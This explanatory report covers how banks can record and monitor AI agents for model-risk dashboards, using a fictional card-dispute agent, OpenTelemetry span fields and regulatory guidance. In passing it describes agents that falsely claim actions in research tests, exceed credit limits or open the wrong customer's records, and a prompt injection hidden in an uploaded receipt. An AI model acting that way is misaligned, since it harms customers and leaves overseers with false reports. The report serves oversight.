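# Recording and monitoring AI agents in banks for model-risk dashboards

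## AI agents, telemetry and model risk in a bank

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out steps, using tools, to complete a task. The tools are other software, such as a program that returns a customer's transactions or one that posts a payment. Banks have long used models to estimate things like the chance that a borrower will default, and they have established ways of monitoring those models for error. Agents also take actions, so a bank that lets one read customer records, send letters and move money needs a record of what the agent did and a way to condense thousands of such records into numbers that a risk manager can read.

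Use of AI agents in financial services is spreading, though good figures are scarce. In the TechRadar opinion piece *Financial Services’ next AI risk is the workflow nobody can explain*, an executive of the automation company UiPath says that 48% of UK financial services executives work at firms that use agentic AI, and that more than a quarter report limited or no controls to ensure compliance. UiPath sells software for managing agents, which is a reason to treat the figures with some caution.

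### A model that estimates and an agent that acts

The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* defines a model as a quantitative method that turns input data into "quantitative estimates". A credit-scoring model fits this definition because it takes a fixed set of facts about an applicant (income, debts, missed payments) and returns one number. Model risk is the risk of loss or harm from a model that is wrong or misused. The Federal Reserve points out that even a sound model with accurate outputs can carry high risk if a bank misapplies it. Agents fall outside that guidance, but the same concern applies to them.

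For comparison, take a card-dispute agent. The agent, its bank and all their numbers are fictional. When a cardholder disputes a charge, the agent handles the case with four tools:

- `read_transactions` returns the card transactions on an account.
- `send_letter` sends a letter to a customer.
- `issue_credit` puts money back on an account, up to $500 without a person's approval.
- `escalate` hands the case to a member of staff.

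A tool call is a request the agent makes to one of these tools. A run is everything the agent does on one dispute, from the initial request to the outcome. The agent completes 20,000 runs a week.

An agent's run has many steps, whereas a score comes from a single calculation. The agent might read the customer's complaint, call `read_transactions`, find that the charge dates from an earlier month, call the tool again, issue a credit and send a letter. The language model picks each step once it has the last result, so the sequence isn't fixed in advance, and an early mistake can carry through to the end. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) reports an average of 6.6 to 8.7 tool calls per task for agents built on three language models in simulated airline and retail customer service.

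An AI agent can also produce different results from identical runs, whereas a scoring model normally gives the same applicant the same score every time. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026), an agent built on GPT-5 attempted each of a set of computer tasks ten times. It succeeded at least once on about 78% of the tasks but all ten times on only about 36%, so the result varied between attempts on about 42% of them. Newer models have since overtaken GPT-5, and these rates may well have changed.

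Turning off a language model's randomness does not always make its output consistent. The temperature setting controls how much chance enters the choice of each word. *LLM Output Drift* (2025) reports tests of several models on financial tasks, in which some were 100% consistent at a temperature of zero, while another was only 12.5% consistent at any temperature. An agent can also reach the same outcome by different paths. For example, two runs of the card-dispute agent may read different records and both end in a correct credit. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) treats consistency of outcome, path and cost as separate properties, and notes that varying paths make compliance auditing harder.

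A credit score has no effect until a loan officer or another system uses it, whereas an agent's call to `issue_credit` moves money immediately. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), which supervises national banks in the United States, tells its examiners that a simple rules-based agent with authority to start transactions could present greater risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafting. On this view, an agent's permissions are a better guide to its risk than its sophistication.

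The bank may not control the model inside the agent. A scoring model usually stays the same until the bank replaces it, but a language model often runs on its supplier's computers, and the supplier can change it. PYMNTS's *OCC Brings Agentic AI Into Bank Examinations* reports a warning from the law firm Polsinelli that a vendor can switch underlying models, or introduce agents, under a contract that predates those capabilities. A validation (the bank's formal check that a model performs as expected) may therefore describe a system that has since changed. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the OCC recognizes that validation at a single point in time may not suffice for such systems. If so, the bank has to rely more on monitoring between validations than it does for a scoring model.

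### Telemetry, traces and spans

Telemetry is the data a running system produces about its own activity. Banks already collect it from most of their computers, mainly to check whether services are running and how fast they respond. For an agent, the most important records are traces and spans. A trace is the linked record of one run, and a span is the record of one timed step within it.

If the card-dispute agent settles a simple case in 30 seconds, the trace might hold one span for the whole run and, inside it, a span for each language model call and tool call. The tool calls might take 0.4 seconds for `read_transactions`, 0.6 for `issue_credit` and 0.5 for `send_letter`, while the language model takes most of the remaining time. Because every span carries the identifier of its trace, an investigator can put the steps back in order months later.

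OpenTelemetry, an open standard for such records, provides common names for what they contain. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* uses `invoke_agent` for calling an agent and `execute_tool` for running a tool. It also defines separate fields for the model that the bank's software requested and the model that produced the response, which can help the bank detect a supplier's changes. The conventions still have the status "Development", so a bank that adopts them should expect some names to change.

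A bank's older records often lack the steps between input and decision. A UiPath executive writes in TechRadar that traditional audit records often keep the inputs to a process and the final decision. These are enough to reconstruct a credit score, since a known formula connects them, but not an agent's decision, since the agent's steps differ from one run to the next.

### The three lines and the dashboard

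Banks commonly divide responsibility for risk among three lines. The first is the business that runs the agent, here the card operations department, which answers for the agent's results day to day. The second is the risk function, which challenges the first on whether the agent is fit for its task and whether the limits on it are tight enough. The third is internal audit, which checks whether the other two do their jobs. This division depends on real independence. The Federal Reserve describes effective challenge as the work of objective experts with enough standing to bring about changes, and expects internal audit to evaluate the bank's practices without repeating the validation.

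A bank's risk managers regularly monitor its models and agents on a model-risk dashboard, which displays a set of indicators. Each indicator is a measurement with a defined numerator, denominator, period, owner and threshold. For a credit-scoring model, the dashboard traditionally shows four indicators, given below with invented readings.

| Indicator | What the bank compares | A possible reading |
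|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Predicted defaults with actual defaults | The model predicted 3.0%; 3.4% of borrowers defaulted |
| Input stability | Today's applicants with those in the data behind the model | Self-employed applicants rose from 12% to 21% |
| Overrides | Decisions in which staff set the score aside, as a share of all decisions | 6% |
| Overdue validations | Models past their review date, as a share of all models | 4 of 210 |

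These measures suit a scoring model well. It affects the bank only through the score it produces, so it makes sense to track whether the scores were right, whether applicants still resemble the ones the model was built for, and whether the people who use it trust it. Overdue validations show whether anyone has checked the model recently.

### A correct answer from the wrong file

Suppose a customer named Maria Lopez disputes a charge of $84. The agent calls `read_transactions` with the account number of a different Maria Lopez and receives three months of that woman's spending. It finds no charge of $84, calls the tool again with the right number, and sees that a shop charged the card twice. It then credits $84 and sends a polite and accurate letter.

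The agent has opened the records of a customer with no connection to the case, and those records are now in the text it uses to write its letters, but none of the four indicators would move. Accuracy would hold because reviewers who check the outcome would mark it correct. Input stability would not change because the dispute was ordinary in size and type. Nobody overrode the agent, because a credit below $500 needs no approval and so nobody looked. The validation is still in date. If this happened in one run per thousand, it would happen 20 times a week, or about 1,040 times a year, without changing the accuracy figure. Ordinary technology monitoring would not help much either because, as Steptoe notes, an agent can remain operational while taking unauthorized actions.

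The error shows up only when someone uses the trace to compare the account number in the tool call with the one in the dispute.

Experimental evidence exists for the general problem, though not for this particular case. Cao and colleagues checked whether agents that completed their tasks had also followed the rules, reported data truthfully, done what they claimed to have done, respected the customer's wishes and answered the customer's questions. When success also required meeting these conditions, the success rate on retail tasks fell from 79% to 58% with GPT-5 and from 68% to 16% with Mistral-Large-3. Depending on the model and the setting, between 27% and 78% of apparent successes involved at least one violation. One recurring fault with GPT-5 was that it told the customer it would take an action but never made the tool call.

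GPT-5 judged whether the agents met these conditions. This is a weakness because it graded its own runs along with the others, although people who checked 150 of its assessments agreed with 89% of them. The results can't be used to estimate how often a card-dispute agent would open the wrong file, because the tests involved no bank and all three models scored perfectly on referring to the right customer's account. But they are good evidence that a high success rate is little indication of how an agent reached its result.

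### The purpose statement

Whether the Lopez run counts as a failure depends on what the bank allowed the agent to do. The bank's purpose statement sets out what an agent may do, with which data and tools, and when a person must approve. *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (Mayer Brown, 2026) quotes the OCC's suggestion that a bank state these boundaries "in terms that can be tested rather than as a general capability description". It also reports the OCC's view that activity outside the approved purpose may count as a control failure even when the result looks reasonable. By that standard, the Lopez run failed regardless of the letter's quality.

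A purpose statement for the card-dispute agent could have five lines:

1. The agent starts a run only for a card dispute that the bank has logged, and each run deals with one dispute.
2. It reads transactions only from the account under dispute, and none more than 120 days old.
3. It sends letters only to the holder of that account, at the address on file, using approved templates.
4. It credits only that account. Credits for one dispute never total more than the disputed amount, or more than $500 unless a person has approved them first.
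5. If the disputed amount exceeds $500, or the customer reports a stolen card or identity, it calls `escalate` and issues no credit until a person replies.

A program can check every line against records and return yes or no. It could not do this with "Resolves card disputes promptly and fairly". The wording of line 4 also matters because the limit in the purpose statement applies to the whole dispute, while the limit inside `issue_credit` applies to a single call. Two credits of $400 on the same dispute would each pass the call limit but together exceed the dispute limit.

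### Drift, misuse and unexpected tool actions

Drift is a change over time in an agent's inputs, behaviour or results relative to an approved reference period. For example, the card-dispute agent might escalate 8% of its runs, or 1,600 a week, in the month the bank approves it, then only 3%, or 600 a week, after the supplier updates the language model. Every run may still comply with the purpose statement, because line 5 requires escalation in some cases and allows it in others. The change is visible only in the aggregate, and it could be an improvement or a sign that the agent now settles cases that a person should see.

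Misuse occurs when a person, inside or outside the bank, uses an agent for a purpose the bank has not allowed. For example, an employee curious about a neighbour's spending might log a false dispute on the neighbour's account, then read the summary that the agent writes for the case file. All five lines hold here too. The dispute is in the log, and the agent read the right account for it. The employee is at fault, so a check on the agent's conduct alone would not detect the misuse.

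An unexpected tool action is a tool call outside the agent's purpose statement, or one within it that is inconsistent with the task or past behaviour. The two $400 credits issued without approval on an $800 dispute were outside the purpose statement. Sixty calls to `read_transactions` on one account, in a dispute where three would be normal, need an explanation even though they are within the purpose statement.

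The categories overlap because misuse describes someone's intention and an unexpected tool action describes an event. For example, a fraudster might hide instructions in a receipt uploaded as evidence, telling the agent to credit a different account. Hiding instructions in material an agent reads, to make it act for someone else, is called prompt injection. The bank would probably see the strange credit first and learn about the fraudster later, if it kept the receipt.

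## What supervisors ask banks to record and show

In the United States, no federal banking rule specific to AI agents specifies which events a bank must log or how long it must keep the logs. Examiners still ask about these records, and older payments laws require evidence that an agent's traces can help supply. The European Union has binding rules on logging, though some of them fit an agent that handles card disputes better than others.

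### The April 2026 guidance

On 17 April 2026 the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced the 2011 guidance on model risk, which bankers knew as SR 11-7. The new guidance, which contains the definition of a model quoted earlier, is SR 26-2 at the Federal Reserve and Bulletin 2026-13 at the OCC.

The OCC's bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) describes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving" and places both outside the guidance. It also excludes rule-based software with no underlying statistical, economic or financial theory. Handling a single dispute can therefore involve software both inside and outside the guidance's scope. A statistical model that estimates the chance of fraud is in scope, but the agent that reads the estimate and issues the credit is not, nor is the fixed rule that blocks a credit above $500. A dashboard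 that followed the guidance's scope would track the fraud estimate but not the credit the agent issued.

The guidance is not enforceable, even for the models it covers. The OCC states that failure to comply will not lead to supervisory criticism, and it expects the guidance to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets. According to KPMG's *Model Risk Management*, however, supervisors can still criticize a bank when insufficient risk management is linked to unsafe or unsound practices or to violations of law. The exclusion of agents also does not mean that a bank may leave them uncontrolled. Roval AI's *SR 26-2 lands*, a company blog post, quotes the guidance as saying that a bank's own risk management and governance should guide the controls on tools outside its scope.

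### Room to innovate, or a gap

The main argument for the exclusion is that generative and agentic AI change too fast for definitive guidance to be practical. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, writes that regulators have signalled this view. Supervisors also want to encourage adoption. Campbell (2026), in *Bowman*, reports that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, is working with regulators abroad to emphasize innovation in banking and favours lighter oversight for low-risk AI. New rules may also be unnecessary if existing examination methods still work, which is roughly the view Harker (2026) takes in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*.

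Critics reply that the exclusion removed a structure without replacing it. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* points out that under SR 11-7, each model had an owner, an independent validator, performance thresholds and monitoring obligations. Agents often work in networks, where the output of one becomes the input of the next, so it is harder to name the person responsible for the result. State attorneys general have taken the dispute to Congress and want it to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies, according to Pape (2026) in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*.

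Bowman has some sympathy with both positions. Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) reports that she called for an assessment of whether existing AI guidance is "fit for the future", and noted that the revised model guidance does not cover generative or agentic AI.

The argument from speed seems stronger for controls than for records. A bank that sets a credit limit too high can lower it next month, but if it didn't log which accounts its agent opened, it probably can't recover that information later, however good the eventual guidance is.

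In April, the agencies promised to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future". Such a request invites comments and often comes before new guidance. In July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described it as planned. It does not seem to have appeared by late November, as Hare, Steelman and colleagues (2026) do not include it among the sixteen recent developments they list for the law firm DLA Piper in *Bank Regulatory News And Trends*. Omission from a law firm's round-up is weak evidence, so a bank would need to check with the agencies to be sure.

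The FDIC has published a request that is separate from the promised one. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* describes it as a consultation on how the FDIC examines banks' technology. The request mentions agentic AI, and one of its questions is how examiners can tell unsafe adoption from properly controlled experiments.

### The OCC's framework for examiners

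On 4 November 2026, the OCC issued Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence*, with a framework to help examiners evaluate banks' use of AI. The framework partly fills the gap left by the April guidance, as it applies mainly to the generative and agentic systems which that guidance left out. "Super intelligence" is the federal government's new term for what it previously called artificial intelligence, so the title does not imply that banks use systems more capable than people.

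The framework creates no new expectations for banks. Crowell & Moring's *OCC’s AI Examiner Framework* (2026) explains that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Most of the framework's suggestions are things a bank "may" or "could" do. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) notes that examiners may refer to the framework in upcoming examinations. A bank can therefore use it to predict their questions, but it would be wrong to present it to staff as a list of legal duties.

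The OCC groups sixteen components under six pillars. For the card-dispute agent, they would cover roughly the following:

- Purpose concerns what the agent may do, which the bank has set out in its five-line purpose statement.
- Risk concerns the consequences of a wrong output or action, such as a credit to the wrong account or a letter that reveals a stranger's spending.
- Control concerns what prevents unauthorized or unsafe actions, including the $500 limit inside `issue_credit`.
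- Oversight concerns who monitors the agent and who is accountable for it.
- Resilience concerns whether the bank could detect a morning of wrong credits, stop them, repair the damage and still handle disputes that afternoon.
- Assurance concerns the evidence that the controls still work, which comes from testing, documentation, audit and checks on suppliers.

The OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. Whether an agent or a clerk makes the mistake, a wrong credit is an operational risk and a misleading letter is a compliance risk. This suggests that a dashboard should also show an agent's indicators to the people who already manage those risks. If the indicators appear only on a page for AI specialists, the head of card operations may never see them.

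### Four tiers of risk

The framework also includes an illustrative method for sorting AI uses into four tiers. The profiles and examples below follow Crowell & Moring's account.

| Tier | Typical profile | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1, critical | Acts directly and with some or full autonomy; high impact; hard or impossible to reverse | Autonomous payments, real-time credit decisions, release of fraud holds |
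| 2, high | Acts directly or weighs heavily in a decision; a person monitors and can intervene | Letters and messages that an agent initiates, AI-assisted underwriting, handling of money-laundering alerts |
| 3, moderate | Supports a decision that a person must review; reversible; little sensitive data | Summaries of internal documents for credit memos |
| 4, low | Takes no direct action; no exposure of customer or financial data; a person stays in full control | Internal productivity tools, general questions from staff |

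Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) lists five factors that affect the tier: the consequence of the decision, whether it is reversible, the system's autonomy, the sensitivity of the data and whether the bank can trace an output to a reason. The OCC does not prescribe a scoring formula or a fixed set of controls for each tier, according to National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems*.

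The card-dispute agent is hard to place in a tier. It initiates communications with customers by sending letters, which suggests Tier 2, but it also issues credits, which are more like the autonomous payments in Tier 1. The bank could argue for Tier 2 because the credits are small and it can usually reverse them.

That argument has a weak point, because the Tier 2 profile assumes that somebody actively monitors the system and can intervene in practice. At 20,000 runs a week, the agent completes about two a minute, day and night. A manager who reads a weekly report could not stop a bad credit before it went out. To defend the lower tier, the bank would need to show who was watching, what they could see and which actions they stopped. Similarly, Crowell & Moring say that approval and intervention records can help show whether human oversight was effective.

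### Purpose, monitoring, documentation and reporting

Four of the sixteen components bear most directly on an agent's records, and the first is purpose. Besides the testable boundaries described earlier, a bank may document what an agent is not designed to do and who or what may invoke it, both before deployment and after a material change, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). The card-dispute agent's purpose statement does not specify who may start a run. If it did, the bank could check whether the employee who logged a false dispute to look at a neighbour's spending was allowed to open dispute cases.

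Mayer Brown adds that the OCC contemplates an inventory linking each use of AI to its owner, provider, permissions, deployment status and monitoring. The dashboard would take its list of agents from this inventory. Without it, a bank could report excellent figures for the agents it knows about while a department runs an unregistered one.

A purpose statement helps little with monitoring unless the logs contain the same facts. Crowell & Moring advise banks to consider whether they can compare a system's logged actions with what it was permitted to do. A log entry showing only that `read_transactions` succeeded would not have exposed the error in the Lopez case.

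Morrison Foerster report that a bank may set its performance metrics and thresholds according to a system's potential consequences, autonomy, expected variability and rate of change. Monitoring may also cover average performance and rare events that could cause material harm. For the card-dispute agent, that would mean counting wrong files separately, since they would not show up in an average.

The framework also refers to "in-line real time observability", meaning the bank can see what a system is doing while it does it. A weekly dashboard can't provide this. For an agent that moves money, the bank would probably need fast alerts for individual actions and indicators that update less often for trends.

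For documentation and auditability, the framework's considerations include records sufficient to reconstruct significant AI actions, according to a second article in National Law Review. The National Law Review analysis cited earlier recommends that banks preserve relevant inputs, sources, tool calls, approvals, overrides and system changes. This list comes from a law firm and has no legal force, but it is a sensible starting point.

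Each item on the list provides information that the others don't. Suppose a customer complains in March about a refusal in January. The input shows what the customer wrote, and the tool calls show which transactions the agent read. If the supplier replaced the language model in February, only a record of system changes would show that the current agent isn't the one that made the decision. Some of these records will contain sensitive customer data, which limits what a bank may keep.

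The framework's reporting component comes closest to describing a dashboard. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, internal reports may include material uses of AI, accountable owners, significant changes, control exceptions, incidents, customer remediation, concentrations and the results of assurance work. Remediation here means putting things right for customers harmed by an error. A concentration is heavy reliance on one supplier or system, such as six agents that all run on the same language model.

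The four traditional indicators for a credit-scoring model cover hardly any of this. To report control exceptions, a bank must first define them and then find them in the traces.

### What examiners have been asking

Examiners were asking about AI well before the November framework. In June 2026 Reuters reported, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that the OCC and the Federal Reserve had made AI a standing topic in routine examinations. Tolomia (2026), summarizing the report for Quartz, writes that examiners raised AI in writing and in person, and pressed banks on higher-risk functions such as lending, customer verification and sanctions screening. The agencies treated these inquiries mainly as fact-finding and had not required particular practices.

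By October the reported questions were more specific to agents. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) carries a Reuters report that the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC were asking what limits banks place on AI systems, how they monitor and approve the systems' actions, and whether they can clearly track and audit an agent's decisions. The agencies also asked how banks keep agents from exceeding their authority, whether people remain involved in key decisions, and how a bank can shut down an autonomous system.

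The reports rely on unnamed sources, and the three agencies declined to comment on the October report. The reports are better evidence of which topics examiners raise than of what they consider a good answer. Still, the October questions closely match the later framework. To answer the question about tracking decisions, a bank would have to find a run and show its steps, because a policy document would not be enough.

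State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). On 16 September 2026 their umbrella group, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, published an AI supervisory framework with scoping questions, a document request list and an optional worksheet for tiering. Each state decides how far to adopt the framework. National Law Review's *CSBS Releases Artificial Intelligence Supervisory Framework for State Examiners* stresses that it is discretionary and creates no substantive requirements.

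State examiners may request documents including AI inventories, risk assessments, testing and validation materials, reports to the board or management, and examples of what an AI system has told consumers. According to Mondaq's *State Financial Regulators Release AI Supervisory Framework*, if a bank denies using AI or gives an unclear answer, the examiner may also check its lists of vendors, software and recent product changes before moving on. This is a reasonable precaution because a supplier can add an agent to a product the bank bought years ago. Unlike the OCC's framework, the state framework is also meant for institutions that want to assess their own programs.

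### Duties that already apply in the United States

Existing law applies to agents' work even without new rules for agents. Card disputes, for example, fall under consumer law, mainly Regulation E for debit cards and Regulation Z for credit cards. Both require a bank to keep evidence of its compliance for two years. Neither mentions traces or tool calls, but if an agent investigates a dispute and decides the outcome, its records may be the best evidence that the bank complied. Two years of records for the card-dispute agent would cover about 2.1 million runs.

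Violating these laws can have consequences that departing from the OCC's framework cannot. Examiners may issue a "matter requiring attention", a formal finding that a bank has to correct. According to Crowell & Moring, OCC and FDIC standards that took effect on 2 November 2026 allow this only for an actual violation of banking or related law, or for an imprudent practice that meets certain criteria for financial risk. A missing trace would not usually meet that test by itself, but a mishandled dispute might, and the bank would find it harder to defend itself without the trace.

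### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires logging only for systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 12, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The recorded events must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and help monitor the system once it is in use. For most systems, the Act does not list the fields a log must contain, so a bank would have to decide whether to record, say, the account number in every tool call.

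Article 19 requires the provider, which develops a system or puts its name on it, to keep the logs under its control for a period suited to the system's purpose and for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for the deployer, which uses the system. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change the period. A bank that builds its own agent may be both provider and deployer.

A special provision requires financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance to keep the logs as part of the documentation they already maintain under financial services law. The logs of a high-risk agent therefore belong with the bank's other regulatory records. The bank has to check which retention period applies to those records, because it may not be able to delete everything after six months.

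The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing a person's creditworthiness, with an exception for detecting financial fraud. An agent that scored loan applicants would usually be covered, but the card-dispute agent probably would not. The duties for listed uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, moved that date to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI built into regulated products, the new date is 2 August 2028.

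A European bank's card-dispute agent would still face logging rules under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since 17 January 2025 and covers financial firms' information technology whether or not it uses AI. Firms must record all technology-related incidents. Detailed rules under the act, in Delegated Regulation 2024/1774, also require them to log events related to access, changes, system activity and network traffic, and to protect the logs against tampering and deletion. Each firm decides how long to keep its logs, based on why it records them and its assessment of the risks.

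DORA is therefore the more relevant of the two laws for this agent, although its purpose is resilience and security. An engineer could confirm from a log that the agent logged in properly and that `issue_credit` responded in 0.6 seconds, even if the log didn't include the agent's reasons for giving the customer the credit.

### The United Kingdom and Singapore

In the United Kingdom, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) sets out its model-risk expectations in supervisory statement SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024. The statement applies to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate regulatory capital. Its definition of a model is broader than the American one because both inputs and outputs can be qualitative. An agent that reads a complaint and writes a decision could plausibly count as a model, and the statement has no exclusion like the one in SR 26-2.

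The PRA expects a bank's model inventory to record each model's intended use and compare it with the actual use, and expects the bank to monitor performance on an ongoing basis. For an agent, comparing intended with actual use is close to checking its tool calls against a purpose statement. A supervisory statement is not legislation, but a bank that ignores one should expect to have to explain why to its supervisor.

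Singapore has addressed AI more directly. In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) consulted on guidelines for AI risk management that would apply to all financial institutions and cover generative AI and agents. Institutions would be expected to keep an up-to-date inventory of their AI uses, assess each one by its impact, its complexity and their reliance on it, test it before deployment and monitor it afterwards. MAS guidelines are not legally binding, but MAS can consider how well an institution follows them when it assesses that institution's risk.

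| Source | What a bank must or may record | For how long | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SR 26-2 and OCC Bulletin 2026-13 (US) | Development, validation and monitoring of traditional models; agents are out of scope | None required | No |
| OCC Bulletin 2026-54 (US) | May document purpose, monitoring results, reports and records that allow it to reconstruct significant actions | None required | No |
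| State supervisors' AI framework (US) | Examiners may request inventories, risk assessments, test results and board reports | None required | No; each state decides whether to use it |
| Regulations E and Z (US) | Evidence of compliance, including in the handling of card disputes | Two years | Yes |
| AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 (EU) | Automatic event logs for high-risk systems | At least six months; financial institutions keep the logs with their financial services documentation | Yes, from 2 December 2027 for credit scoring |
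| DORA and Delegated Regulation 2024/1774 (EU) | Technology incidents; events concerning access, changes, system activity and network traffic | The firm sets the period for logs | Yes, since 17 January 2025 |
| PRA SS1/23 (UK) | Model inventory, intended and actual use, performance monitoring | None set | Supervisory expectation, not legislation |
| MAS guidelines, as proposed in November 2025 (Singapore) | AI inventory, risk assessments, testing and monitoring | None set | No, but MAS can weigh observance |

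## What an agent system can record, event by event

OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI (GenAI) define names for most of what the card-dispute agent does during a run, but not for several facts that matter to a bank. Some of the most useful fields are empty unless someone turns them on.

### One run as a tree of spans

Suppose a furniture shop charges a customer's card $620 twice, and the customer disputes the second charge. Because the amount is above $500, the purpose statement requires the agent to call `escalate` and wait for a person before it issues any credit. The trace might look like this, where indentation marks a step inside another step and the numbers are seconds.

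```
Span                                  Start    Duration
invoke_agent card-dispute-agent         0.0     1,528.0
  retrieval dispute-procedures          0.1         0.3
  chat model-a                          0.4         4.6
  execute_tool read_transactions        5.0         0.4
  chat model-a                          5.4         6.1
  execute_tool escalate                11.5     1,500.4
    human_approval                     11.7     1,500.0
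  chat model-a                      1,511.9         5.2
  execute_tool issue_credit         1,517.1         0.6
  chat model-a                      1,517.7         7.3
  execute_tool send_letter          1,525.0         0.5
  chat model-a                      1,525.5         2.4
  outcome                           1,527.9         0.1
```

The run lasts a little over 25 minutes, but the agent works for only 28 seconds and spends the rest waiting for a member of staff. Most disputes need no approval, so their traces would have about ten spans instead of thirteen. At that size, 20,000 runs a week would produce roughly 200,000 spans.

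OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* gives each field in a span a requirement level. Software that follows the conventions always records required fields, and records conditionally required fields when a stated condition holds, usually that the value is available. Developers may leave out recommended fields if they have a reason to. Opt-in fields are off by default.

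| Span | Required, or required under a condition | Recommended | Opt-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| `invoke_agent` | Operation; provider; agent name, identifier and version; conversation identifier; model requested; error type | Model that answered; input and output tokens | Instructions; messages; tool definitions |
| `chat` (model call) | Operation; provider; conversation identifier; model requested; error type | Model that answered; input and output tokens; temperature; reason the model stopped | Instructions; messages; tool definitions |
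| `execute_tool` | Operation; error type | Tool name, type and description; call identifier | Arguments; result |
| `retrieval` | Operation; data source; provider; model requested; error type | Server address | Query; documents found |
| Human approval | No convention | No convention | No convention |
| Outcome | No convention | No convention | No convention |

### From the request to the tool call

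The outermost span, `invoke_agent`, identifies the agent in `gen_ai.agent.name` and the conversation in `gen_ai.conversation.id`. It can also hold token counts. Tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write, and suppliers usually charge by the token. If the five model calls in the example read 23,900 tokens and the software also records that total on the agent's span, a query that adds up every span counts those tokens twice and returns 47,800.

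Each model call has its own span, with `gen_ai.operation.name` set to `chat`. `gen_ai.request.model` records the model requested, and `gen_ai.response.model` records the model that produced the response. OpenTelemetry only recommends the response field, but a bank needs it later to explain a change in behaviour. OpenTelemetry also warns that the provider field reflects the recording software's best knowledge and may differ from the actual provider, because some platforms pass requests on to models from other companies.

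Token counts, in `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens` and `gen_ai.usage.output_tokens`, also roughly show how much the agent has read. An agent normally sends the history of the run so far with every model call, so the first call here might contain 2,100 input tokens and the last 6,000. A last call of 60,000 would suggest that a tool had returned far more data than a dispute requires.

The tool spans matter most for the Lopez case, in which the agent opened a stranger's file before finding the right one. With default settings, the trace would contain two `execute_tool` spans with `gen_ai.tool.name` set to `read_transactions`. Neither would have an error type, because both calls succeeded. The account numbers would be recorded only in `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments`, which is opt-in because it may contain sensitive information, so a bank could follow the conventions and still have no record of whose file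 its agent opened.

The conventions allow `error.type` values such as `timeout` and `500`, a common code for a server failure, and let developers define new ones. A bank could use `policy_refused` for a call that a control blocked. Without a separate value, a blocked attempt to credit the wrong account would be hard to distinguish from a brief network fault.

An agent may have called a tool even if the trace has no span for it. Applications often run tools directly in their own code, and OpenTelemetry encourages developers to add spans by hand for any calls that automatic recording does not cover. If the team that wrote `issue_credit` forgot to add a span, the credits would reach customers' accounts without appearing in any trace.

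### Retrieval, approval and outcome

In the example, the software looks up the bank's dispute procedures before the first model call. The `retrieval` span can identify the document store in `gen_ai.data_source.id`. Recording the search text and the documents found is opt-in. Under the conventions, each document's entry should include at least an identifier and a relevance score. That would be enough to show that the agent had relied on last year's procedure, provided the bank gave each edition its own identifier.

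The conventions define no operation for human approval, so the bank has to design that span itself. It should record who the approver was, what the agent proposed, what the approver decided and when they opened the case. The opening time matters because the 25 minutes in the example include time in a queue. An approver who opened the case after 24 minutes and 55 seconds spent only five seconds reviewing the $620 credit.

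The bank also has to define the outcome. A model call can record why the model stopped, but a value such as `stop` means only that it finished generating text, not that the customer got the money. Some outcomes arrive long after the trace has ended, such as a customer complaint three weeks later. The bank can connect a later outcome to the run only if the records of both contain the same case identifier.

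### Keeping the text itself

Instructions, messages and outputs are the largest and most sensitive part of the record. OpenTelemetry describes three ways to handle them. By default, software leaves them out. It can also record them on the spans, which suits test environments and storage that already meets privacy rules, or store them elsewhere and put only a reference on the span. OpenTelemetry recommends the last option for live systems with large volumes or sensitive data, because it allows separate access controls.

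With the card-dispute agent, an engineer could then see that a call to `read_transactions` took 0.4 seconds without seeing the transactions, and an investigator with permission could follow the reference to the full text. A bank can also avoid storing some of the text by having software check it first. For example, the software could compare the account in the call with the account in the case and write a field such as `account_matches_case: false`. That would reveal the Lopez error without putting either account number on the span. Redaction and sampling (keeping only some of the traces) raise further problems that belong with the security of the record.

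### Metrics and evaluation events

A metric is a running measurement that software aggregates across many operations, so it takes little storage and updates quickly. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI metrics* requires a metric for operation duration, `gen_ai.client.operation.duration`, and recommends one for token usage, `gen_ai.client.token.usage`, when the token count is readily available. Both are histograms, which count how many measurements fall into each range of values.

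The suggested ranges are too coarse for some of a bank's purposes. Each token boundary is four times the previous one, so 4,096 is followed by 16,384. If the agent's typical input tripled from 5,000 to 15,000 tokens, the calls would stay in the same range, although the average would rise. The highest duration boundary is 81.92 seconds, so a run that waited 25 minutes for approval would fall in the same range as one that took 90 seconds. The bank can set its own boundaries, and should probably do so before it collects data for a reference period.

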